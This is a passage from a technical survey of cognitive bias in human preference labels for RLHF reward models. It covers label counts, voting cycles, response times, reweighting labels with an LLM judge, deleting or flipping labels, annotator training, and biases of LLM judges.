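makes the formula match the data exactly. This is the counterpart, for preference labels, of Armstrong and Mindermann's first step. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't solve it. If the developer assumes that all defaults are zero, the majority on each pair shows which answer is better, though not by how much. But that assumption excludes the very biases that the developer wants to find.

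### The number of labels needed

Even when a developer knows β and there are no defaults, a difference that people barely notice takes many labels to detect. Suppose A is either better than B by δ or worse by δ, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of getting the direction wrong. From Xing's bound, the number of labels must be at least

3.24 / (β² × δ²)

For a difference of 1, the minimum is 4 labels at β = 1, 324 at β = 0.1 and 32,400 at β = 0.01. At β = 0, no number of labels is enough. Doubling the attention that annotators pay to the difference cuts the minimum to a quarter.

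When people split evenly on a comparison because nobody can see the difference, extra labels for it are almost worthless. The standard formula still treats an evenly split comparison as the most informative kind, so developers who use it to choose what to label may collect more labels there.

### Cycles in real votes

Xing looked for loops that don't sum to zero in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs of models with few votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Cyclic patterns, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. If a single score per model explained all the votes, sampling noise would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

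The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Using one score per model loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and perhaps 0.001 after a correction for noise. The evidence also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). So a single score describes these votes quite well. The good fit does not settle how much of that score reflects quality and how much reflects shared biases.

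Xing cautions that uneven attention is only one possible cause of the cycles, because the votes come from many people and prompts. Consistent people can produce a cycle when a developer pools their choices. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each majority has log-odds of 0.69, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.08 and no reward function fits them. They also show that a reward model that distinguishes answers more finely can expose more of these cycles.

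Such cycles may be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produced a cycle in the paper's simulation.

A single annotator can also produce a cycle by using a different criterion for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds test data this way, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that choosing differently on different occasions is not irrational either, since a person may hold several rankings and draw on a different one each time. A cycle is therefore not evidence that anyone made a mistake.

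### Response times

Other measurements might show how large a difference is when labels can't. Xing's second case study uses an earlier perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known.

The same difference moved the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

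Participants also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for one step of true difference. This resembles a default, although people may look longer at the option they are about to choose.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) use response times to learn how strongly people prefer one option, which can reduce the number of labels a developer needs. It is less clear whether response times would reveal hidden differences. In the experiment with the bars, larger differences were easier to see. An annotator who never notices a false statement may choose quickly, and that fast response would look like a clear and correct preference.

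### When a choice counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that we divide behaviour into preferences and errors to satisfy the preferences, not to predict the behaviour. Even perfect predictions of every label would therefore not determine how to divide the labellers' behaviour into preferences and errors.

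To call a choice biased, a developer needs a standard outside the choice. This can be the correct answer, the annotator's own considered view, or a judgment from another source, such as an expert, a community or, in the method of Horter and colleagues, a language model.

All of these standards let a developer overrule the people whose preferences the model is meant to learn, which could be called paternalistic. If annotators like long, warm answers and a company treats this as a bias, it may be replacing their taste with its own. Economists have a similar dispute about people who break the rules of rational choice. As *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains, some people may break a rule deliberately and consider it rational to do so, in which case the rule may be the wrong standard.

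One reply is that people recognize some of their errors when shown them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers let them reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had selected. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. According to the study's appendix, 60% of participants selected all six rules, but about a third also selected at least one control rule, so some may have agreed to rules without much thought.

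The reply is strong for the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also tested physicians, who judged some combinations of symptoms more probable than one of the symptoms alone. When 24 physicians discussed their errors afterwards, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed, according to a passage from Tversky and Kahneman's paper that Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Physicians probably did not misread these medical questions, because 60 of 62 said they took "symptom X" to mean one symptom among others, not the only one.

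In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness and colleagues report that fewer people made this error when they had a small incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. People can check for themselves the rule they are breaking, and they usually accept it. A developer who corrects the label is helping annotators pick the more probable option, as they were trying to do.

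For matters of taste or value, the reply is much weaker. An annotator who prefers gentle feedback to blunt feedback has broken no rule, and may still prefer it after thinking it over. If they do change their mind, it may be because of how someone put the question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a problem about lotteries, and some changed their view after hearing an argument for one side. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* describes existing tests of whether people stand by their choices as involving "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'". A lesson about probability can at least be correct, but if the lesson is about the right tone for an answer, a different teacher might have persuaded the same annotator of the opposite.

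Many preference labels involve both fact and taste. An annotator may choose a reassuring answer that gives the wrong drug dose over a brusque one that gives the right dose. The developer can cite pharmacology to justify correcting the judgment about the dose, but not to justify penalising reassurance.

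## Lowering the weight of choices that look biased

Horter and colleagues use an LLM judge as their outside standard for bias. The judge scores how biased the chosen answer looks, and a high score lowers β for that label, which reduces its influence on the reward model. Earlier methods varied β by annotator or by question. Here, β depends on the chosen answer, so two annotators who answer the same question differently get different βs.

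The paper gives two examples of why the chosen answer matters. Someone with statistical training may well answer the Linda problem correctly, and that label is worth keeping even though the question is designed to mislead. When a physician fixes on asthma, the answer suggests anchoring, although nothing about the case invites a mistake.

### From a bias score to a weight

For each label, the judge gives a score D between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that bias influenced the choice. Then

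β = σ(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the score at which β equals one half, and k sets how steeply β falls around θ. Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40 on one dataset. On the other, they used k = 100 and set θ to the median score of the training answers.

| D minus θ | β at k = 30 | β at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.953 | over 0.999 |
| −0.05 | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.05 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
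| +0.10 | 0.047 | under 0.001 |

With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, a score of 0.3 gives a β of about 0.95, and a score of 0.5 gives about 0.05. With k = 100, the formula is close to a switch that keeps or drops each label.

Training then adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum, over all labels, of

−ln σ(β × (reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer))

This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that each label has its own β. When β is near 0, a label's loss stays near ln 2 for any moderate rewards, so the label hardly affects training.

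### One question with four labels

Suppose four annotators compare a sound answer with a biased one, and three of them choose the biased one. Let d be the reward of the sound answer minus that of the biased one. If all four labels share the same β, the loss is

−ln σ(βd) − 3 ln σ(−βd)

It is lowest when σ(βd) = 1/4, which means d = −1.10/β, so the biased answer stays ahead at every positive β.

Now suppose the judge scores the sound answer 0.3 and the biased one 0.5. The loss becomes

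−ln σ(0.953d) − 3 ln σ(−0.047d)

and is lowest at about d = +2.6. The sound answer now has the higher reward, although three out of four annotators chose the other one. The order flips once the β of the sound label is more than three times that of each biased label. Here it is 20 times as large, so one sound label could outweigh up to 20 biased ones.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that no positive β can represent people who predictably pick the worse answer. That finding concerns models of choice, in which the probabilities of the two choices sum to 1. The probabilities don't sum to 1 when β depends on the chosen answer: at d = 2.6, the formula gives a 92% chance that an annotator chooses the sound answer and a 47% chance that they choose the biased one.

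The method is therefore a way of weighting labels, not a new model of how people choose. Horter and colleagues say it can be viewed as reweighting. A developer could get a similar result by leaving β at 1 and multiplying each label's loss by 0.953 or 0.047. The order would flip at the same ratio, and d would be +1.9.

The weights have the same effect when the judge is wrong. If three people choose an answer for good reasons and the judge scores it 0.5, while a fourth carelessly chooses an answer that the judge scores 0.3, the careless choice still gets the higher reward, by the same 2.6 points. The judge's scores can also create a preference where annotators have none. If people split evenly between a warm answer and a brisk one, and the judge scores the warm one 0.5 and the brisk one 0.3, the best-fitting reward is 3.8 points higher for the brisk answer.

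### Two datasets and simulated annotators

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that researchers had written to trigger known biases. The smaller set, BRU, comes from *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A psychologist developed its 205 multiple-choice questions with advice from a medical data expert. The questions cover eight biases, from the base rate fallacy, which is ignoring how common something is (40 questions), to the conjunction fallacy (15).

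The larger one, CogBias, is the collection of management decisions that Malberg and colleagues built to test language models for 30 biases. Horter and colleagues used 29 of the biases, leaving out stereotyping because they consider it a social bias. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on the dataset, so Horter and colleagues needed special permission.

The researchers reduced every question to a choice between two answers, one sound and one biased. For BRU, they used the dataset's correct answer as the sound one, and a language model picked the option that best matched the relevant bias. For CogBias, they used the dataset's own bias measure to find the least and most biased options.

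The "correct" answers in CogBias are less clear-cut than those in BRU. In the anchoring test, for example, no share of a marketing budget is correct on its own, and the bias shows only when a model answers the two versions differently. Accuracy on CogBias therefore means agreement with the option the measure scores as least biased.

The researchers created the labels without human annotators. Each training question had one label for the sound answer and three for the biased one, so the majority was always wrong. They trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B on these labels, then used it to train Mistral-7B to answer the questions. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model answer each prompt several times and favours the answers that score above the group's average. The penalty coefficient was 0.04, equivalent to an optimisation strength of τ = 25. Answers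 could be at most 15 tokens long and had to contain a readable A or B.

### Results

The table shows how often each model gave the sound answer or, for the judge, how often it rated the biased answer as the more biased of the two. Guessing between A and B would give 50%.

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.8% | 9–10% |
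| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |
| The judge | 82.2% | 98.0% |

The method improved on the untrained model by 25.2 points on CogBias (95% confidence interval 23.3 to 26.9). The test had 2,900 questions, and the model answered each one ten times. With a different base model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0%.

Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The models started out as pretrained models rather than chatbots, and a reply without a readable A or B can't count as correct. GRPO gave a bonus for readable answers.

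The BRU result is much weaker. Its test set had only 21 questions, one or two of them on the conjunction fallacy. The gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant, and the trained model did no better than a coin toss.

On both datasets, the new method did much better than training with a fixed β. Horter and colleagues tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, as well as a random β for each question, and all performed about equally badly, as the worked example predicts. These baselines show how closely RLHF follows a biased majority, but they were almost certain to fail, so beating them is only weak evidence for the new method.

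Horter and colleagues also varied the number of biased labels per question on CogBias.

| Biased labels for each sound one | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge | Ratio of βs needed to put the sound answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | over 1 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% | over 3 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% | over 5 |
| Random number | 49.3% | 83.7% | varies |

The results match the algebra. When the labels are split one to one, a fixed β gives the two answers equal rewards, and the model is right about half the time. When biased labels outnumber the others by three to one or five to one, it is almost always wrong. Accuracy with the judge's βs falls as the biased majority grows, because the βs must differ more to overturn a larger majority.

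A further experiment tested whether the judge should also consider the question. It used the formula

β = σ(k × S × (θ − D))

where S is the judge's estimate of how likely the situation is to involve bias. On BRU, accuracy was 50.2% with both scores, 54.6% with only the score for the chosen answer, and 9.4% with only the score for the question. Horter and colleagues conclude that adding S makes the method worse. But the version without S appears to be the same formula as in the main experiment, where it scored 49.2%. Two runs of one method thus differed by more than the two methods did.

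The collapse to 9.4% also results from the design. A score for the question gives all of its labels the same β, so it can't overturn a majority. Varying β by question can help when annotators judge some questions better than others, as in the earlier example with easy and hard comparisons, but the simulated annotators did equally badly on every question.

To check for side effects, the researchers tested the CogBias model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Its score fell by 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant (the confidence interval for the change is −1.1 to 0). The result is reassuring, but one benchmark is little evidence for their claim that the method preserves general performance.

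They also tested whether the training carried over to 100 anchoring questions from another source, CogBias. The model trained on BRU was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. The gain was statistically significant, but the trained model was still wrong more often than right.

### How much depends on the judge

Results on CogBias varied greatly between biases, and the judge's accuracy explains most of the variation. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 points on each of the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Across all biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the gain was 0.84. The average accuracy of 67.6% therefore combines biases on which the trained model is usually right with others on which it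 is almost always wrong.

Horter and colleagues point out that a judge no better than chance did no further harm, but models trained with a fixed β were right only 1.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly fall further. The untrained model, which averaged 42.4% across all biases, is a fairer comparison. If the fixed-β model was about as bad on those four biases as on average, the new method left accuracy there at around 3%. A developer who used the method with a poor judge could end up with a much more biased model than they started with.

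The sharp divide between biases may also reflect how Malberg and colleagues built the dataset. They wrote one pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in each scenario's details. Horter and colleagues split the questions so that every bias appears in both training and testing. A model could therefore learn a rule that works for one template, such as choosing the lower number, without learning to avoid the bias. Testing anchoring across datasets guards against this, and the gain in that test was much smaller.

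The judge in CogBias was another version of Mistral-7B, which compared the two answers in both orders and picked the more biased one. It was consistently wrong on some biases, so CogBias used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which ones and reverse the judge's scores on them.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows mathematically why such reversals work. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided that someone knows to reverse its verdicts. Finding this out for CogBias took 580 labelled examples. The researchers also used labelled questions to choose k and θ, and they knew which bias each question involved. A developer with ordinary preference data would first have to obtain the labels and identify the bias in each question.

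Twenty examples can also mislead. A rule that reverses any judge that gets fewer than half of them right would mistakenly reverse a judge with a true accuracy of 60% about one time in eight.

To see how well the method tolerates a worse judge, Horter and colleagues added random noise to the bias scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They then compared the average gap between the two βs when the judge was right with the average gap when it was wrong. The gap was 1.84 times as large when the judge was right, and this ratio fell to 1.12 with the most noise. They conclude that the method is fairly insensitive to the judge's errors.

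But they did not train any models on the noisy scores. A ratio above 1 also doesn't guarantee the right order, because one β must be more than three times the other to overturn a three-to-one majority. The results for individual biases are more direct evidence, and they show that the method fails when the judge performs close to chance.

Horter and colleagues expect that even a weak judge could be good enough, citing research in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. In their experiments, the trained model was less accurate than the judge on both datasets. This is unsurprising on BRU, because the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a far more capable model, and the training set had only about 164 questions.

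### Deleting or flipping the same labels

A developer with such a judge has simpler options. They could delete every label whose chosen answer the judge flags as biased, or flip those labels to favour the other answer. They could also ignore the annotators' labels and train on the judge's verdicts. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with any of these.

Adjusting β, deleting labels and flipping labels would have been hard to tell apart in their experiments, because every question had labels for both answers. If the weights are close to 1 and 0, only the labels that agree with the judge still count, so the reward model learns the judge's verdict on every question. Deleting the other labels would do the same, and flipping them would add three more labels in favour of that verdict. The experiments therefore show that an LLM judge can overrule a biased majority, but not that adjusting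 β is a better way to use the judge than deleting or flipping labels.

Weighting could work better than training on the judge's verdicts on matters of taste. If the judge finds no bias in either answer, the annotators' choices should determine what the model learns, whereas training on the verdicts would replace their preferences with the judge's. Neither dataset can test this, because every question in them has an answer that counts as correct.

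The method might also need changes before it could work this way. The judge picks the more biased of two answers, so if it detects no difference, both should score about 0.5. With θ = 0.40, both labels would then have a β of only about 0.05, and the annotators' choices would count for little even though the judge found neither answer more biased.

Prompting is another alternative that needs no training. Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-4 the BRU questions in their original multiple-choice form, and it answered 33.2% correctly. Accuracy rose to 79.0% when they asked it to define the relevant bias and look for it, and to 68.3% when they asked it to check for cognitive biases in general. These figures aren't comparable with the results for two-option questions, but they suggest that a capable model can avoid many of these errors when prompted to look for bias.

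Yeh and Li (2025) compared deletion and flipping on ordinary preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. They tested 13 ways of cleaning four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset using direct preference optimisation, and had a separate reward model score the trained models' answers. The table gives the average scores when suspect labels were found by asking GPT-4o or by taking a majority vote of six public reward models.

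| Treatment of suspect labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Six reward models, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Deleting labels worked better than flipping them in every case shown here, though not for every method Yeh and Li tested. On all four datasets, flipping labels based on GPT-4o's judgments produced a worse model than leaving them unchanged. But a reward model scored the results, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the six that voted. Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no independent standard for which labels are correct.

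Their explanation is that flipping a label helps only when the annotator picked the worse of two answers. They read 50 of the suspect HelpSteer2 comparisons and found many with vague prompts or simple greetings, where both answers were generic or made up, so flipping the label couldn't fix the comparison.

This problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Horter and colleagues, where one answer always counts as correct, so flipping might have worked well there, especially on BRU, where the judge was right 98% of the time.

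Flipping labels did help in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which built a dataset of 26 million comparisons using LLM judges that saw similar examples labelled by people. Adding the discarded comparisons with their labels flipped consistently improved the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had also found that flipping suspect labels, or training on them with less certainty, reduced the harm they did.

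Human guidance seems to have mattered a great deal to Liu and colleagues' results. In a smaller experiment, filtering by people raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by LLM judges alone raised it by only 0.1, which could be chance. An LLM judge without human guidance may therefore be less useful on ordinary comparisons than on questions about well-known biases.

### When each comparison has one label

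Public datasets also differ from the simulated one in that each pair of answers usually appears only once, with a single label (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*). If that label is biased, lowering its weight leaves almost no information about that comparison.

Suppose 100 comparisons have one label each, 75 of them biased and 25 sound. With a β of 0.05 for the biased labels and 0.95 for the sound ones, the reward model learns almost entirely from the 25 sound labels. These could be enough if the model can learn a general lesson from them, such as that vivid detail doesn't make an answer better. If the judge is always right, flipping the biased labels would give 100 correct ones. Horter and colleagues included a sound label for every training question, even when they varied the number of biased ones, so they didn't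 test whether the method works without one.

Lin and colleagues propose a way to filter comparisons without a judge. They train a reward model and keep only the comparisons where its scores for the two answers differ widely. When GPT-4 judged 512 comparisons from HH-RLHF 12 times each, its judgments matched the original label less than half the time in the fifth of comparisons with the smallest score differences, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

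This filter removes close calls, where random errors are most common. It is less suited to removing a bias that most annotators share, because such a bias can produce a large difference in reward. In the example with four labels, the first reward model would give the biased answer a clearly higher reward, and the filter might well keep all four labels.

### Learning the weights

A developer can measure which labels help the reward model instead of asking a judge which ones look biased. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a small set of trusted comparisons. They calculate how a slight change in each training label's weight would affect the trained reward model's error on the trusted set, then raise the weights of labels that reduce the error and lower the others. They can also learn a rule that predicts a label's weight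 from its text and apply that rule to new labels.

They tested this on 155,577 comparisons by visitors to Arena, the public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. The trusted set was 6,796 comparisons about maths, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. On further comparisons of the same kind, the reward model's loss was 0.578 with learned weights, 0.619 with the best method that only kept or dropped labels, and about 0.68 with equal weights, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

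This is the best evidence that graded weights can work better than deletion on real human choices. But it doesn't show that an LLM judge could supply those weights, since Driss and colleagues learned theirs from thousands of trusted comparisons. The improvement may also have little to do with cognitive bias. Most of the training data came from general conversations, so the weights may have helped mainly by favouring labels about technical subjects.

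Weights are harder to learn without trusted data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns them from signals such as the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. When 20% or 30% of labels were flipped at random, the wrong labels mostly received different weights from the correct ones. At 40%, the weights of the two groups overlapped much more, and on HH-RLHF they were almost indistinguishable. In the main experiments by Horter and colleagues, 75% of labels were wrong in a consistent direction. A method that relies on the model's own signals would probably treat those labels as correct.

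*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is the reverse of what it should be. This approach can give a proper model of choice. If ε is the chance of a flip, then

P(sound answer) = (1 − ε) × σ(d) + ε × σ(−d)

and the probabilities of the two choices sum to 1. In the example with three biased labels and one sound one, assuming no flips gives d = −1.10, while assuming that ε = 0.8 gives d = +2.4. Such a model can therefore represent a majority that picks the worse answer, but the four labels fit both assumptions equally well, so the value of ε has to come from somewhere else. The paper estimates it from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is, and the difference in reward. These may help to find careless labels, but they don't directly measure whether a bias affected the choice.

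There is also evidence against weighting. In an appendix on preference data, Li reports that weighting comparisons by outside signals of reliability had no effect or did harm on six real datasets. Weighting by a score for cognitive bias might work better, but no one has shown this with real annotators.

No independent replication of the work by Horter and colleagues appears to have been published by early December 2026. Cost shouldn't prevent one, since a full training run takes about 36 hours on two A10 graphics cards. A more informative experiment would use real annotators' choices, include some questions of taste, and test weighting, deletion and flipping with the same judge's scores.

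## Changing the questions or the judges instead

Lowering the weight of suspect labels corrects a dataset after people have labelled it. A developer could instead change the labelling task so that people choose differently, or have a language model do some of the judging.

### Teaching people to fit the formula

Most of the corrections so far adjust the model of human choice to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's choices fit the model. Participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point or two for most moves, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught everyone these rewards first so that they could check how closely the choices followed a given formula.

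They steered people towards one of two formulas from the section on simulations. One formula uses a clip's total reward, and the other uses its regret (how far the vehicle fell short of the best it could have done).

In the first study, the screen showed each clip's total reward or its regret, without telling people to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised choosing by it. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for total reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). A follow-up trained people on the delivery game and then tested them on a spaceship game.

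The table shows how many choices matched each formula, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that formula.

| Change | People per group | Match with total reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
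| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, and the two small decreases were not. But the tests treat every label as separate evidence, and each group in the last three rows had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect. The researchers suspect that regret training failed to carry over to the spaceship game because the training was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned to add up rewards.

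The researchers then fitted a reward to each group's labels and tested how often it led to near-perfect play. Steering people usually improved the result, even in the two cases where the match with regret did not improve. The exception was training towards total reward, where the labels fitted the formula much better but the learned reward did worse. This formula needs comparisons in which one clip ends early, and the dataset had too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for such comparisons, the learned rewards led to near-perfect play more often.

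Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third formula, based on how much a clip improves the expected total, but the question moved them significantly towards the regret formula. The researchers could see this only because they knew the true reward, which a developer does not know.

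Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not what they value. That is plausible in a game where the researchers set the point values. But someone judging advice to a grieving user has to rely on their own values, and training might change what they think good advice is.

Training also risks teaching people to answer in whatever way is convenient for the algorithm. The paper argues that even with a perfect description of people's natural choices, a developer might want them to follow a different formula because it might be easier to compute with. In every control group in the table, choices matched regret better than total reward. Training people to add up rewards therefore teaches them to ignore where the vehicle ends up, which they normally consider. An argument for such training is that a label is useful only if the algorithm interprets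 it as the annotator meant it.

The two formulas predict the same choices for ordinary preference labels, as explained earlier. None of these studies was designed to reduce a cognitive bias, but they show that a few words in the question can change both the labels and the reward.

Telling people what their labels are for may change their choices too. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants accept or reject offers of money, and told some that their decisions would train an AI. This group tended to reject unfair offers, though they could have earned more by accepting them. The researchers conclude that the group relied on intuition, but a person could also reject an unfair offer after careful thought.

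### More time and written reasons

In laboratory reasoning tasks, time limits make some predictable errors more common, so giving annotators more time might help. The evidence from labelling is only correlational. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that they said an AI had taken from company reports. People who took longer accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones.

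Annotators can also take longer because they are undecided. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether writing reasons before choosing reduces bias in preference labels. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators selected a reason for each choice, such as accuracy or helpfulness, but the link between these reasons and agreement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, some participants wrote sensible reasons for an answer they had rejected, so a sensible reason may not show why someone made a choice.

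### "No preference" and repeated questions

A "no preference" option can keep a bias from deciding close comparisons. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, 20 prefer B and 40 can't decide. If each undecided annotator counts as half a vote for each answer, A gets 60% and the higher reward. If the undecided annotators have to choose and all pick B because it is longer, B gets 60% and the higher reward instead.

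People often choose a tie when they can. Ties made up 29.4% of one set of Chatbot Arena votes, according to *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties. They are more common when the models are closely matched, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for close pairs. Yet labelling guidelines typically rule ties out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) suggests that this has probably pushed people's choices towards the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers may already be making those choices fit the formula without meaning to.

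The option to declare a tie introduces an error of its own, because some people will use it when they have a slight preference. In simulations, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found that splitting ties into half-votes made estimates more precise but understated real differences. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that leaving the option out also distorts the size of differences. Neither design helps when an annotator misses a flaw, such as a security hole in a program, because the annotator may sincerely have no preference.

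Repeating questions shows which labels are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With two options, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choice at that rate. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

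Like filtering out inconsistent annotators, this removes random error. Labels affected by a bias that makes the wrong answer seem much better would remain, and would make up a larger share of the data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recommends recording how long each choice takes, which standard datasets omit. Response times can improve estimates of a population's average preference, but the average still includes any bias that people share.

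### AI help for annotators

An AI assistant can supply facts that annotators lack, but annotators may also copy its mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low. It was right on 60.5% of these, and people working alone were right 69.3% of the time.

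Showing people the AI fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning and verdict removed the overall benefit. People then did better than unaided raters when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. The evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were working alone.

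When a question has several reasonable answers, suggestions can pull people towards the model's view. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw those labels first, they applied 81–87% of them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. The number of excerpts labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

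GPT-4's score for matching the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (out of 1) when the humans had seen its suggestions. This looks like anchoring, and it makes the model seem better than it is.

Small details of the task can add a bias of this kind. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors.

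### Biases of LLM judges

Replacing human annotators with LLM judges avoids fatigue and saves money, and the practice has become integral to training reward models, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). But LLM judges also have biases, some stronger than people's.

Sensitivity to the order of the options is one example. In *CogBias* (2026), which shares its name with the dataset in the previous section, 30–66% of three models' choices on one set of tests depended on the order. The human annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* did not significantly favour the first or second answer. A developer can detect this bias by asking the judge the same question twice, with the order reversed the second time.

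Length is harder to deal with. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found them even more vulnerable to wordy answers than to order. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Length is part of what "verbose" means, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong, but they relied on it more than people did.

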